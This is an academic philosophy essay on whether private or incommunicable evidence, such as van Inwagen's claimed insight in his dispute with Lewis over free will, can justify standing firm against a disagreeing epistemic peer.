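# Private Evidence as a Symmetry-Breaker in Peer Disagreement

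## Peer disagreement and the case for treating both sides alike

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what people should believe when they learn that someone apparently just as competent holds a contrary belief. For example, two forecasters with the same data may disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, or two economists may disagree about interest rates. Philosophers who work on the subject set aside matters of taste and concentrate on questions that have a true answer, or that the parties can reasonably take to have one.

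Some people who disagree with a peer appeal to private evidence, which is evidence that one party has but cannot, at least for now, share with the other. Examples might include an intuition, a religious experience, or a person's knowledge that she is awake and sober. Whether private evidence can justify standing firm depends on why anyone should give way to a peer at all. The main argument for giving way is that the two sides are in symmetrical positions, and private evidence might break that symmetry.

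### The restaurant bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gave the debate its standard example. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before. Usually they agree, and when they don't, each has been right as often as the other. Neither is especially tired or has had more wine, and neither felt more or less sure than usual while doing the sum. Christensen thinks the diner who got $43 should become much less confident in that answer, and probably about as confident in $45 as in $43. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen remarks that even opponents of his general position tend to accept this verdict. They disagree with him about what explains it and how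 far it extends.

Philosophers usually describe such confidence as credence, a degree of belief given as a probability between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), the diners compromise between their degrees of confidence in any one figure, not between the figures themselves. Having equal credence in the two figures therefore does not mean believing that the share is $44.

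The two diners are epistemic peers, meaning that each is about as well informed and as able as the other to judge the question in dispute. Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, counts people as peers when they are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning powers and background information. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a stricter test, under which a peer is someone you think is just as likely as you to be right *if the two of you turn out to disagree*. The two tests can give different results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is very confident that the planet is warming and thinks her acquaintance Taylor is just as likely to judge the matter correctly. She might still think that if Taylor turned out to deny the warming, there would be a 95 percent chance that Taylor was the one in error. The diners pass Elga's test as well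 as Feldman's, because their track record covers the occasions on which they disagreed.

Conciliationism is the view that people who disagree with a peer should move their confidence substantially towards the peer's. On its best-known version, the equal weight view, a peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as one's own. Kelly rejects this view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, but illustrates it with an agnostic whose credence that God exists is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.3. Conciliationists need not always average, however. Christensen imagines reaching a credence of 0.92 in some claim, after lowering it slightly to allow for his own mistakes, and then learning that a peer reached 0.91 in much the same way. Her near-agreement suggests that he did not make a mistake, so he should go above 0.92, whereas averaging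 would take him below it. Steadfastness, the opposing policy, is keeping all or most of one's confidence after learning that a peer disagrees.

First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed question. For the diners, it is the total on the bill, the tip rate and the number of people at the table. Higher-order evidence concerns what evidence exists or how reliably someone has judged it. The friend's answer of $45 matters as higher-order evidence. It adds nothing to the figures on the bill, but it raises the chance that somebody, possibly oneself, has miscalculated.

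Evidence of this kind can require a person to lose confidence even in a correct answer. Christensen describes a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she had earlier been given a drug that makes 99 percent of people get such calculations wrong. She ought to have a colleague check the dose before the patient gets it. This is true even if she is among the 1 percent who still calculate correctly, because she can't tell that she is.

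### The argument from symmetry

With these terms in place, the case for treating both sides alike is short.

1. Leaving aside the reasoning in dispute, each party has as much reason to suspect a mistake of his or her own as to suspect a mistake by the other.
2. Neither party may use the disputed reasoning as a ground for trusting the other less.
3. So neither party has a legitimate ground for favouring his or her own view.

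This conclusion does not quite amount to conciliationism, because someone might admit to having no ground for favouring her own view and still hold on to it. Christensen supplies the missing step with a medical example. Two doctors disagree about which of two diagnoses is right. One has credence 0.65 in diagnosis A and 0.35 in diagnosis B, and her colleague has the reverse. Suppose the first doctor knows from long experience that her colleague is *slightly* more reliable. Then she should treat the patient for B, although her own reasoning still feels persuasive to her and her colleague's does not. If her colleague's slightly greater reliability should move her past 0.5, it is hard to see why equal reliability should not move her all the way to 0.5.

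Premise 1 is a factual claim about particular people, and in many real disputes it is false. Elga emphasizes this with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible, and also about souls, withholding treatment from terminally ill infants and the place of rights in ethics. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think, because of these other disagreements, that Beth is more likely to be wrong. By Elga's test Beth is then not her peer, and the argument does not apply to their disagreement. It is debatable whether this is a legitimate way to avoid the argument, since Beth can say the same about Ann, but it does mean that the argument works best on questions that can be separated from other controversies, as arithmetic can.

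### Independence

Philosophically, the argument depends mostly on premise 2, which applies the independence principle that one must judge a peer's reliability without using the reasoning in dispute. Christensen introduces the principle to rule out this kind of bad reasoning: "She says not-P. But P is true, so she has got this one wrong, and I needn't worry about what she thinks." A diner who reasoned this way could dismiss anyone. Christensen asks us to picture him getting $43 at a table with 17 expert mental calculators who all got $45. His argument would be exactly as good against the 17 experts as against one friend, and it would be absurd for him to rely on it, even if $43 happened to be correct.

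Elga offers a different defence. Two equally skilled friends watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. Suppose that one of them could reasonably be 70 percent confident of being right simply because the judgement was hers. They then judge a long series of races without learning the results, and she gives herself a 70 percent chance of being right in every disagreement. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them and, treating the races as independent, would be almost certain that her record was better than her friend's. She would have concluded that she was the better judge just by comparing her friend's verdicts with her own. Elga rejects this as bootstrapping and concludes that the right figure was 50 percent from the start.

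The principle still leaves a person with plenty to go on. She may not appeal to the steps of her calculation, but she may appeal to facts *about* it: that she used a pencil, that she has had three glasses of wine, that the sum involved carrying a lot of 1s and her friend tends to forget them. Elga builds such facts into his statement of the equal weight view, which comes to this:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{I am right}) = P_{\text{prior}}(\text{I am right} \mid \text{we disagree, in circumstances } C)$$

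"Prior" here does not have to mean earlier in time. It means with one's reasoning about the disputed issue set aside. The circumstances C cover whatever one has learned about the conditions of the disagreement, described coarsely enough that weighing them does not involve doing the disputed reasoning all over again. If you think beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80 percent of disagreements that arise in hot weather, and the two of you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80 percent confident that the mistake is hers. (A friend who announces a share larger than the whole bill is a harder case for the principle.)

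One obvious reply for defenders of steadfastness is that my own judgement deserves extra weight because I have to reason from my own point of view. Christensen answers with two watches of the same make and with equally good records, one reading 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of them gives me no reason to trust it more. He grants that a watch is not part of a person's mind, so he adds a case described from the first-person point of view. Two forecasters with equal records are going to study the same data. Each admits beforehand that if they end up at 55 and 45 percent for rain, either is as likely as the other to have blundered. Each also expects that her own reasoning will look convincing to her if they disagree. When they do disagree, her convincing-looking reasoning gives her no new ground for blaming her colleague, because she already expected to have it.

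The other reply is that the person who got it right may keep her view for that very reason. In an example from Kelly that Christensen adapts, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, one person arrives at 0.2, and her peer arrives at 0.8. If both move to 0.5, the difference between good and bad reasoning seems to have vanished. Christensen agrees that the two are not equally rational at the end, since the second person has still mishandled the original evidence. But he denies that the first may ignore her peer. She has acquired misleading evidence that she made a mistake, and following misleading evidence is not irrational. This seems right about the restaurant, where getting the sum right feels no different from getting it wrong. It is less clear that it settles every case, and much of the appeal of private insight is the idea that being right sometimes does feel different.

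### One body of evidence, one attitude

If two people could reach different conclusions from the same evidence without either going wrong, their disagreement would not point to a mistake. Feldman rejects this possibility with his uniqueness thesis, which says that a body of evidence supports at most one attitude to any given claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement. He imagines a detective who has equally strong evidence against Lefty and Righty and knows that only one of them can be guilty. Feldman thinks she clearly may not choose which one to believe guilty, because whatever incriminates Lefty helps to clear Righty, and the only reasonable course is to suspend judgement. By the same reasoning, two detectives who shared this evidence should both suspend judgement.

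Douven (2009) describes how the thesis that there is only one rational response to the evidence supports the symmetry argument. If the thesis is true, two people who respond differently cannot both have responded rationally. Since each regards the other as equally good at assessing evidence, each has as much reason to suspect herself as to suspect her peer.

The uniqueness thesis is strong, particularly for credences. Kelly points out that if 0.7 is the right credence on some body of evidence, then anyone even slightly below it is unreasonable, which is hard to believe. But the symmetry argument can survive with a weaker claim. Christensen finds uniqueness attractive but argues that conciliationists can manage without it, because even if the evidence permits a range of credences, two people who are far enough apart cannot both be within that range, and people near its opposite ends have some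 reason to suspect that one of them is outside it.

### When the evidence is not the same

The uniqueness thesis applies to a single body of evidence, so it yields a verdict on a disagreement only if both sides have the same evidence. Philosophers usually stipulate that they do. Kelly sets up his cases so that neither party has a relevant consideration that the other lacks. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, report that writers on the subject typically treat peers as people who "literally share all evidence", but concede that actual disputants rarely, if ever, do.

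Without the stipulation, people can easily disagree and both be reasonable. In an example of Feldman's, Early hears a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news and goes to bed. Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. When they disagree the next morning, both are reasonable, and neither has misjudged anything. Their disagreement becomes puzzling only if it persists after Late has told Early about the revised forecast.

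A difference in evidence does not always justify people in keeping their beliefs, however. Christensen considers two pollsters who sample different but comparable groups of people and get conflicting results. Each has evidence that the other did not collect, and they may disagree because one sample is unrepresentative, even if neither pollster reasoned badly. But neither has any reason to think that the other's sample is the bad one, so each should move towards the other's view. Even a pollster with a slightly larger sample should move considerably. The symmetry argument therefore requires that the two sides' evidence be equally good, as far as either can tell, but not that it be identical.

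A symmetry-breaker is a consideration that gives one party good reason to think the other is more likely to be mistaken. For extra evidence to count, it must make the other person's error the likelier explanation of *this* disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute, and the other side must not have equally good evidence of the same kind. Both pollsters have extra evidence, so having some is not enough.

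A little arithmetic shows how much turns on the comparison between the two sides. Suppose that exactly one of the diners is right tonight, that their errors are independent, and that they normally get the sum right with probabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$. The chance that the first diner is the one who is right is then

$$\frac{r_1(1-r_2)}{r_1(1-r_2)+r_2(1-r_1)}.$$

If both diners are right 95 percent of the time, the chance that the first is right is one half. The chance is the same if both are right 99 percent of the time, so being very reliable doesn't help against someone equally reliable. But if the first diner has reason to put her own reliability at 99 percent and her friend's at 95, the chance rises to about 84 percent. A fairly small difference in reliability can justify a large difference in confidence, if there is independent reason to believe the difference exists.

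People who invoke private evidence are in effect claiming such a difference. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, suspects that he has some "incommunicable insight" into philosophy and politics that his equally able opponents lack. Christensen objects that van Inwagen's only reason for thinking so is the disagreement itself, which his opponents could cite just as well. Feldman thinks that if both sides have private evidence, neither has an advantage. But a genuine insight is more than a stubborn opinion, and it may give a person something to go on that a diner doing a sum in her head lacks. Can evidence that people are unable to share give them good reason, independent of the dispute, to think that the other side is wrong?

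## What makes evidence private

Evidence can go unshared for several reasons, and only some of them make it private. In Feldman's example of the two weather forecasts, Late knows about the revised forecast and Early doesn't, but only because Late hasn't mentioned it yet. Mentioning it would give Early the same evidence, so the evidence isn't private.

Late might also keep quiet on purpose, perhaps because they have a bet on the weather. Late would still be just as justified in expecting a dry day, since keeping evidence secret doesn't weaken it. Without that evidence, Early would reasonably go on expecting rain. An official who has read a secret report could easily describe it, but the law forbids her to, so in an argument with an outsider the report works much as private evidence does. The difference is that a colleague with the right clearance can read the report and check her interpretation.

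Feldman says that two people have shared their evidence once they have discussed a topic fully and withheld nothing relevant. Bergmann (2009) similarly describes full disclosure as two people telling each other all the relevant evidence they "can think of". Two people can meet either standard and still have different evidence, because nobody can disclose evidence she cannot put into words or does not think of.

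### Evidence that is hard to convey

A doctor may be sure that a patient is seriously ill before she can say which signs alarmed her. If she works it out an hour later, her evidence was private only for that hour. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, quotes van Inwagen's remark that mathematicians are often certain of propositions that they manage to prove only later. The proof differs from the earlier evidence. It shows that the mathematician was right, and a long run of such proofs would show that her hunches are somewhat reliable, but it may not reveal what the hunches rested on.

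Other evidence may be impossible to put into words. Its owner will find this hard to know, since she can observe only that her attempts so far have failed. Van Inwagen calls his philosophical insight incommunicable, but adds "at least I don't know how to communicate it", in a passage quoted by Lougheed in *Disagreement and Change of View*. This uncertainty matters little for deciding what to believe today, because either way the evidence is missing from the discussion. It matters more over time, because if years of trying produce no argument, the owner has some reason to wonder whether she had evidence or only a conviction.

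Private evidence may already be among a person's reasons for a belief. Whitaker points out that if an experience he cannot convey helped persuade him, it already supports his belief. Noticing later that it is private gives him no further reason to be confident.

Pain is different again, because people can describe it quite well. A patient can tell her doctor that the pain is sharp, low on the right side and worse when she moves. The doctor then has good evidence that she is in pain, but his evidence is her report rather than the pain itself. King (2012) makes the general point in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?* that telling people about an experience lets them take account of it but does not give them the same evidence. He means that hearing a description often fails to produce even the same kind of experience, not just that two people can't have one and the same pain. A person's knowledge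 that she is awake and sincere seems to be private in this way too.

A person can misjudge an experience even when only she has direct access to it. Lougheed cites Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that most people, when they first think about it, are badly wrong about their own visual experience. They think they see a wide scene clearly, although human sight is sharp only within a few degrees of the centre. A patient is unlikely to be wrong about being in severe pain, but she could easily be wrong about subtler features of her experience. Privacy also does not make one person's evidence better than another's. Whitaker allows that two people's private evidence might be equally good even though neither has the other's.

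### Skill with a record but no stated grounds

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology*, some philosophers think that a person can be well placed to know something without being able to give her reasons, perhaps because long training lets her recognize patterns she can't quite explain. King gives the example of a golf caddy who has a lower IQ than the golfer but reads short putts better. The golfer should regard the caddy as his superior on whether a five-foot putt will break to the left.

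Suppose the caddy has no idea what she sees in the grass. Her grounds are private, but her record is public, because anyone can count how often the ball goes the way she said it would. If she is right 80 percent of the time and the golfer 60 percent, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree about left or right she has about a 73 percent chance of being correct. The golfer can calculate this too, so he should adopt her view even though she can't give him a reason for it.

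A skill of this kind can therefore be a symmetry-breaker without anyone having to take the expert's word for it. But this works only on subjects where people find out who was right, and King notes that track records are often hard to come by. A philosopher who claims a trained eye for bad arguments about free will can't point to an outcome as clear as a ball rolling left or right.

### Why full disclosure is rare

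In a chapter called *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Ernest Sosa argues that two people can both rationally keep their opinions even when each knows the other is equally intelligent and knowledgeable. According to de Ridder (2011), in *Epistemology socialized*, Sosa suggests, among other things, that each may have a large body of evidence that she can't fully access or articulate. This evidence may make it rational for her to discount the other's opinion.

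Evidence often becomes private through forgetting. A historian who has read about a war for thirty years may be confident that its generals expected a quick victory, but remember only a handful of the letters and diaries that convinced her. If a colleague disagrees, she can show him that handful, but not the rest or the many small lessons she has absorbed about which witnesses exaggerate and which official figures to distrust.

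It is debatable whether forgotten evidence still supports a belief. Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, discusses John Pollock's view that remembering something usually comes with an experience of seeming to recall it, and that this experience gives the belief some initial justification. On such a view, the historian's belief now rests mainly on her seeming to remember, and her colleague may seem to remember the opposite. If the forgotten letters still count as evidence, she has much more support, but she can no longer check whether she read them correctly.

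Even if memories and experiences didn't count as evidence, few people would have exactly the same evidence. King considers a strict conception of evidence that admits only arguments. He imagines two first-rate philosophers who disagree about free will and try unusually hard to match their evidence. They read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences, and spend the same amount of time reading and thinking about the question. King doubts that real philosophers often take so much trouble. People can match their evidence easily when they have very little of it, like two novices on their first day of organic chemistry.

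So Sosa seems to be right that real people seldom disclose all their evidence, but it's much less clear that this entitles them to stand firm. De Ridder objects that disagreement is everywhere in politics, ethics, religion and philosophy, so a person who relied on Sosa's suggestion there would have to believe that in every dispute she has hidden evidence her peer lacks. He finds such a self-image preposterous. The historian's colleague may also have been reading for thirty years, and so may have just as much undisclosed evidence.

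*Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010) takes a view closer to Sosa's. It argues that even peers who know that they share every rational consideration may reasonably regard their evidence as different, and that this can justify their different attitudes. But a mere difference doesn't entitle the historian to favour her own side. King makes the related point that people are rarely exact peers. When it is unclear which of two people has the better evidence, their disagreement still casts some doubt on both beliefs.

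### Genuine and apparent insight

Many claims to private evidence are claims to insight, but "insight" is ambiguous. A genuine insight is a grasp of something true, so nobody can have a genuine insight that free will is incompatible with determinism unless it is. An apparent insight is the experience of seeming to have an insight, and it may be mistaken. Two people can have apparent insights into contradictory claims, but at most one can be genuine.

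Because a genuine insight guarantees truth, it might look like ideal evidence. The trouble is that a person can't be more confident of having it than she is of the claim itself. If $G$ is the proposition that she has a genuine insight that $p$, then $G$ entails $p$, and so

$$P(G) \le P(p).$$

Someone whose credence in $p$ is 0.5 can therefore have a credence of at most 0.5 that her insight into $p$ is genuine. She may have good reasons to become more confident of both, but describing her insight as genuine isn't one of them.

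She can use the fact that she has had the experience. How much this fact supports $p$ depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the experience is if $p$ is true than if $p$ is false. Suppose she has such an experience for 60 percent of the true claims she considers and 20 percent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the experience should raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.75. If she has such experiences equally often for true and false claims, the ratio is 1 and the experience doesn't support $p$, however vivid it is.

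Some philosophers think that having genuine evidence matters even if the person who has it can't tell it from an imitation. Lougheed describes Michael Thune's distinction between internal and external parity. Internal parity concerns what the two sides can cite, such as their arguments and how attractive each view feels to the person who holds it. External parity also depends on facts that both sides may be unaware of, such as whether a reliable process produced the belief. On Thune's reading of van Inwagen, two people can be equal internally while one is better placed externally, and the better-placed person need not give up her belief. That may be the right verdict for an onlooker who knows all the facts, but it doesn't help the two people much, because each can believe that she is better placed.

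### Three tests

People can have evidence without being able to show that they have it. Suppose a man accuses his neighbour of scratching his car, and she remembers spending the whole afternoon at home alone. Her memory is good evidence of her innocence. She can't prove to him that she has it, since a guilty person would tell the same story, but this doesn't weaken it for her. She also has good reason to think he lacks this evidence, because she knows nobody else was there. Many people with private evidence have no such reason. A philosopher may have an intuition about free will without any grounds for thinking that her opponent lacks an equally good intuition on the other side.

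Three questions help to decide whether private evidence can break the symmetry between two peers.

1. *Is there any evidence at all?* The owner must have something more than the disputed belief and a determination to keep it. The answer depends partly on what counts as evidence. On the strict conception that King describes, only arguments that don't beg the question against the other side count, so experiences and intuitions are not evidence. But that conception would also seem to exclude the accused neighbour's memory, which is a good reason to doubt it.

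2. *Does it support the disputed claim?* A sharp pain is excellent evidence that the patient is in pain, but much weaker evidence that she has appendicitis. Feldman considers a kind of private evidence that consists in a person's clear sense that the arguments both sides have heard favour her own view. Whitaker calls this an evidential seeming, because it seems to her that certain evidence supports a certain claim. It tells her something about the claim only if she is good at assessing arguments, and a peer is about as good at that as she is.

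3. *Is it one-sided?* Late passes this test easily, having heard both forecasts. Late's evidence includes everything that Early has and something more. A person with an intuition or a religious experience is usually more like one of Christensen's pollsters, and needs some reason to think that the other side has nothing equally good. It isn't enough that she doesn't know of anything, because she could easily fail to notice evidence that other people are unable to share with her.

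## Incommunicable insight as a reason to keep a philosophical view

Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, two leading metaphysicians, disagreed for years about free will. Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist. He thinks that nobody could act freely if determinism were true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together settled everything that happens. Lewis was a compatibilist and thought that people still could. They discussed the question in many conversations and a long correspondence, and Lewis published a paper about it that van Inwagen greatly admired. Van Inwagen came away certain that Lewis knew and perfectly understood every argument for incompatibilism that van Inwagen knew, yet Lewis remained a compatibilist.

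The dispute between van Inwagen and Lewis is about as close as real life comes to full disclosure between peers. Lewis hadn't overlooked an argument, and nobody could seriously suggest that he lacked talent. Van Inwagen also rejected Lewis's claims that merely possible things, such as talking donkeys, really exist in other universes, and that a person extends through time much as a road extends through space. Lewis understood his reasons for rejecting these claims too.

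Van Inwagen asked how he could be justified in disagreeing with such a man. He tentatively answered that he might have an incommunicable insight, a grasp of some truth or logical connection that he could not put into words or argument.

### Van Inwagen's best guess

He first proposed this in print in *Quam Dilecta*, an autobiographical essay he wrote for *God and the Philosophers* (Morris 1994). The essay explains how he became a Christian after forty years outside the church, and before he gets to Lewis he describes a more familiar kind of reason. He thinks he could write down his reasons for his religious beliefs in a few pages, but he expects that intelligent agnostics and Muslims could accept everything on those pages and carry on as before. If so, some of his reasons may be missing from the pages. They may be like his reasons for thinking that Jane is angry, which have something to do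 with the corners of her mouth and the pitch of her voice. (When he read this passage at a conference, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen doubted that he would find even the few pages easy to write. Van Inwagen admitted that van Fraassen might be right.)

He then suggests that an insight he can't communicate may separate him from Lewis. He calls this only his best guess, but he is confident that there must be *some* good answer to the question of how he can be justified. His views on free will and the rest seem to him undeniably true, and he doesn't want to be what he calls a philosophical sceptic, someone who listens to debate after debate and never declares a winner. He thinks politics raises the same problem. Learned and honest people disagree endlessly about whether capital punishment deters crime, yet few people give up their political opinions as a result.

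Van Inwagen repeated much of this in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), an essay on the Victorian mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen noticed that people quote this principle against religion and hardly ever against anything else, and he replied with a dilemma. If evidence has to be public, like photographs, meter readings and printed arguments, then it doesn't adequately support most philosophical and political beliefs, because the people who have studied it would agree far more if it did. If evidence can include incommunicable insight, then some people's philosophical and political beliefs may be justified, but so may some people's religious beliefs. He found the second option "most attractive, or least unattractive".

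This is a good argument against a double standard. It doesn't show that anyone has an incommunicable insight, and van Inwagen doesn't claim it does. He says he has recorded his conviction that some philosophical beliefs are justified but has not argued for it. He also doesn't think insight could justify everyone's philosophical beliefs. He doubts that anyone would call both Rudolf Carnap's and Martin Heidegger's justified, since Carnap notoriously regarded some of Heidegger's as meaningless.

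*Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that, oddly, van Inwagen's firmest belief is that something justifies him in rejecting the view of a brilliant man who had understood everything van Inwagen could tell him. From this he infers that he must have some justification beyond the arguments he shared with Lewis, since Lewis had those too. But the inference assumes that he is justified, and Lewis's disagreement puts that in doubt. Van Inwagen understandably doesn't want to be a sceptic, but that isn't evidence about free will.

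Another post on the same blog, *Reasonable Disagreement*, makes a better argument on van Inwagen's behalf. Philosophers have reached no consensus on many important questions. The post argues that nothing they can communicate adequately explains this, so some of what they base their views on must be incommunicable. This argument at least starts from an observable fact rather than from one man's confidence. But what philosophers can't communicate might be the influence of temperament, early training or an old mistake, rather than insight. And even if some philosophers do have incommunicable insights, the lack of consensus doesn't help identify which ones.

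### The neural quirk

Van Inwagen returned to the idea in *Listening to Clifford's Ghost* (2009) and in *We're Right. They're Wrong* (2010), his chapter in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement*. The 2010 chapter states the difficulty more sharply. Evidence ought to direct people towards some beliefs and away from others. If it was rational for Lewis to be a compatibilist, his evidence did not direct him away from compatibilism, and so did not direct him towards incompatibilism. If van Inwagen had exactly the same evidence, it did not direct him towards incompatibilism either. Van Inwagen asks how it can then be rational for him to be an incompatibilist.

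Van Inwagen could escape by admitting that either he or Lewis was irrational, but he is unwilling to say this of either. He is tempted instead to deny that they had the same evidence, which requires some evidence that doesn't consist of sentences or diagrams. For example, he can sometimes tell that his wife is angry when nobody else can, but he can't explain how. Chicken sexers, once a favourite example among epistemologists, supposedly sort male chicks from female without being able to say what they are looking for, though his students from farms could not agree on whether such people exist. His last example is the mathematician's unproved hunch. He understands that the logician Kurt Gödel was convinced that exactly one size of infinity lies between the number of whole numbers and the number of points on a line.

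Like the caddy's skill at reading putts, most of these examples can be checked in a way that philosophical views can't. Van Inwagen's wife can confirm that she was angry, and a chick's sex becomes clear as it grows. Gödel's conviction is the most like a philosophical one, because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, but it also gives us the least reason to think the person who held it had a real insight.

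Van Inwagen then applies the idea to philosophy. Suppose one proposition in the free will debate, *p*, entails another, *q*. He can see that it does, although he can't say how, and Lewis can't see it at all. The cause is a "neural quirk", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Some accident of his brain has let him notice a connection other people miss. He would then have evidence that Lewis lacked, and both men could be rational.

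He insists that this would not make him the better philosopher. Lewis's faculties would be just as reliable as his own but not identical, and a difference that doesn't matter on most questions would happen to matter on this one. Similarly, two proofreaders may each catch 95 percent of misprints but miss different ones. Lewis also would not have done anything wrong. In an example from the same chapter, two people rationally believe that Jane is honest, until one of them stumbles on a well-hidden document proving that she has been defrauding her employers. The other person is no less intelligent or careful, and nobody could blame him for not having seen it.

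The story is at least consistent. If it were true, two people could understand all the same arguments, reach opposite conclusions and both be rational. But van Inwagen needs a reason to think it is true of him in order to break the symmetry with Lewis. The person who found the document has such a reason, because he remembers finding it and can read it. Van Inwagen has only his conviction that *p* entails *q*, and Lewis could have told the same story about his own brain.

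### Too much luck

Van Inwagen has his own reason for doubting the story. He holds many controversial views, and able philosophers reject each of them. If he needs a special insight to justify his view of free will, he presumably needs one for each of the others too. If the same quirk of his brain provides them all, it would look less like an accident than like a superior mind, which he was trying not to claim. If each insight comes from a different quirk, then many useful quirks happen to have occurred together in him. He concludes that the idea is tempting but "hard to believe".

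A made-up example shows how much of the idea survives this objection. Suppose a philosopher defends ten controversial views, each with an independent 10 percent chance of resting on a genuine insight that her opponents lack. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. She could therefore reasonably think that she has such an insight somewhere. That doesn't help her much in any particular argument, where the chance is still only 10 percent.

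Her views might not be independent. An insight into the nature of possibility could bear on both free will and Lewis's talking donkeys. That would make the coincidence less remarkable, but someone with a special grasp of such a central concept would be better placed than her opponents across much of metaphysics, and so would not be their peer.

Van Inwagen might instead claim an insight into free will alone, a subject on which he has written a book. But he would then have to justify his remaining views in another way or give them up. Giving them up would take him most of the way to the scepticism he wanted to avoid. If he found another justification, it might also justify his view on free will, and he would no longer need the insight. He would also need some way to tell that his insight is into free will. He can't tell by the strength of his conviction, since all three of the theses on which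 he contrasts himself with Lewis seem to him undeniably true.

By the end of his 2010 chapter, van Inwagen finds it more plausible that he and Lewis had the same evidence, which would mean that either both were rational or neither was. He would like to say that both were. But he imagines Clifford's ghost objecting that, if so, something other than the evidence led him to incompatibilism, and he might as well have tossed a coin. Van Inwagen won't become agnostic about everything controversial, but he admits that he can't answer the objection.

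### Conee on one-sided insight

Van Inwagen worries that he would need to be lucky too often. Earl Conee's *Peerage* (2009) raises a problem that applies even if someone claims only one insight and her opponent claims none.

Suppose that a philosopher follows an argument and vividly seems to see that its conclusion is true. Her peer follows the argument just as well but has no such experience. She may have had an insight that he missed, or she may be under an illusion. Conee argues that because the two are equally able, illusion is as credible an explanation as insight, and so the experience doesn't justify her in keeping her view. He adds that the force of her experience has an ordinary explanation, since people who have lived with a view for a long time come to find it obvious.

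The first part of this argument depends on how common such experiences are. Let $a$ be the probability that someone like her has an apparent insight into a claim if it is true, and $b$ the probability if it is false. Assume that the same figures apply to her peer, and that once we know whether the claim is true, one person's experience tells us nothing more about the other's. If she has the experience and he doesn't, the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is

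$$\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2, this ratio is 1, so her apparent insight and his lack of one cancel out, as Conee's argument requires. But suppose that apparent insights are rare even into true claims, with $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0.01. The ratio is then about 9, enough to raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.90. Without any information about her peer, she would have reached 0.91. His seeing nothing hardly matters, because most people would see nothing whether or not the claim was true.

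Van Inwagen's story is more like the second case, since few people would notice a connection that takes an unusual brain to see. So a peer's failure to see anything need not make illusion as likely as insight. Habituation is a more serious threat. If years of teaching and defending a view make it seem obvious as often when it is false as when it is true, then $a$ and $b$ are equal and the ratio is 1, however rare the experience is.

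Habituation is also a better supported explanation than a quirk. We know that people get used to their opinions, and nobody has independent evidence that van Inwagen's brain lets him see entailments that Lewis's did not. But habituation doesn't explain every case. A student who has the experience on first meeting an argument hasn't had time to get used to it. And if someone defended compatibilism for twenty years and then suddenly seemed to see that it was false, the experience would go against habit. Experiences like these deserve more weight than the settled conviction of a philosopher who has argued for the same conclusion for decades, because he would now find it hard to tell whether his conviction began as an insight.

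### What a one-sided insight would need

Conee does not reject private evidence as such, and in *Rational Disagreement Defended* he describes a case in which it seems to justify a disagreement between peers. Smith has an intuition that any things make up a further thing, so that even the Moon and somebody's left shoe compose an object. Jones considers the same principle and has no such intuition. Each knows this about the other, and neither has any other reason to think the principle true or false. Conee also supposes that a good argument has convinced both of them that an intuition gives a strong reason to the person who has it and no reason to someone who merely hears about it. Both can then reasonably think that it is rational for Smith to believe the principle but not for Jones to.

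Conee still sees a gap here, because someone can reasonably think that a belief is rational and be wrong. He imagines a person who hears, from a seemingly reliable source, that any belief is rational unless it is silly. She might conclude that it is rational for her to believe that an even number of stars in our galaxy went nova in the first millennium AD. That belief isn't silly, but it is only a guess. Conee doesn't treat this counterexample as decisive, because someone that confused about rationality may not really be thinking about rationality.

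If the gap can be closed, Smith may keep her belief, but van Inwagen is in a much weaker position. Smith and Jones have no other evidence about their principle, whereas van Inwagen and Lewis knew many arguments on both sides of theirs. Smith also has an argument that her intuition should carry more weight for her than for Jones, and van Inwagen offers nothing comparable. Besides, on the view that Smith and Jones accept, an intuition makes a belief rational only if nothing defeats it. According to *Peerage*, a peer's failure to see anything after following the reasoning does defeat it.

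A defender of insight can reply that *Peerage* describes the evidence wrongly. Conee treats it as the experience of seeming to see that *p* entails *q*, which somebody under an illusion could also have. But if van Inwagen really does see the entailment, he has better evidence than that experience, because nobody can see an entailment that isn't there. Drunk people often think they are sober, but it doesn't follow that a sober person can't tell that she is sober. In the same way, a genuine insight might justify a confidence that an illusion would not, even if the person under the illusion felt just as sure.

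The reply needs more than the truth of incompatibilism. *p* must actually entail *q*, and van Inwagen must believe this because he sees it, not out of habit and by luck. His insight must also still justify his belief after he learns that Lewis, who was just as good at this kind of reasoning, could not see the entailment. Good reasoning isn't always enough to justify a belief after such a discovery. The drugged doctor in Christensen's example may have calculated the dose perfectly, but she should still ask a colleague to check it. Those who think insight is different have to explain why. They might argue that seeing why something must be so, unlike getting a sum right, leaves a person with no real doubt that she has seen it. John Pittard has developed a theory on which insight can justify someone in standing firm against a peer.

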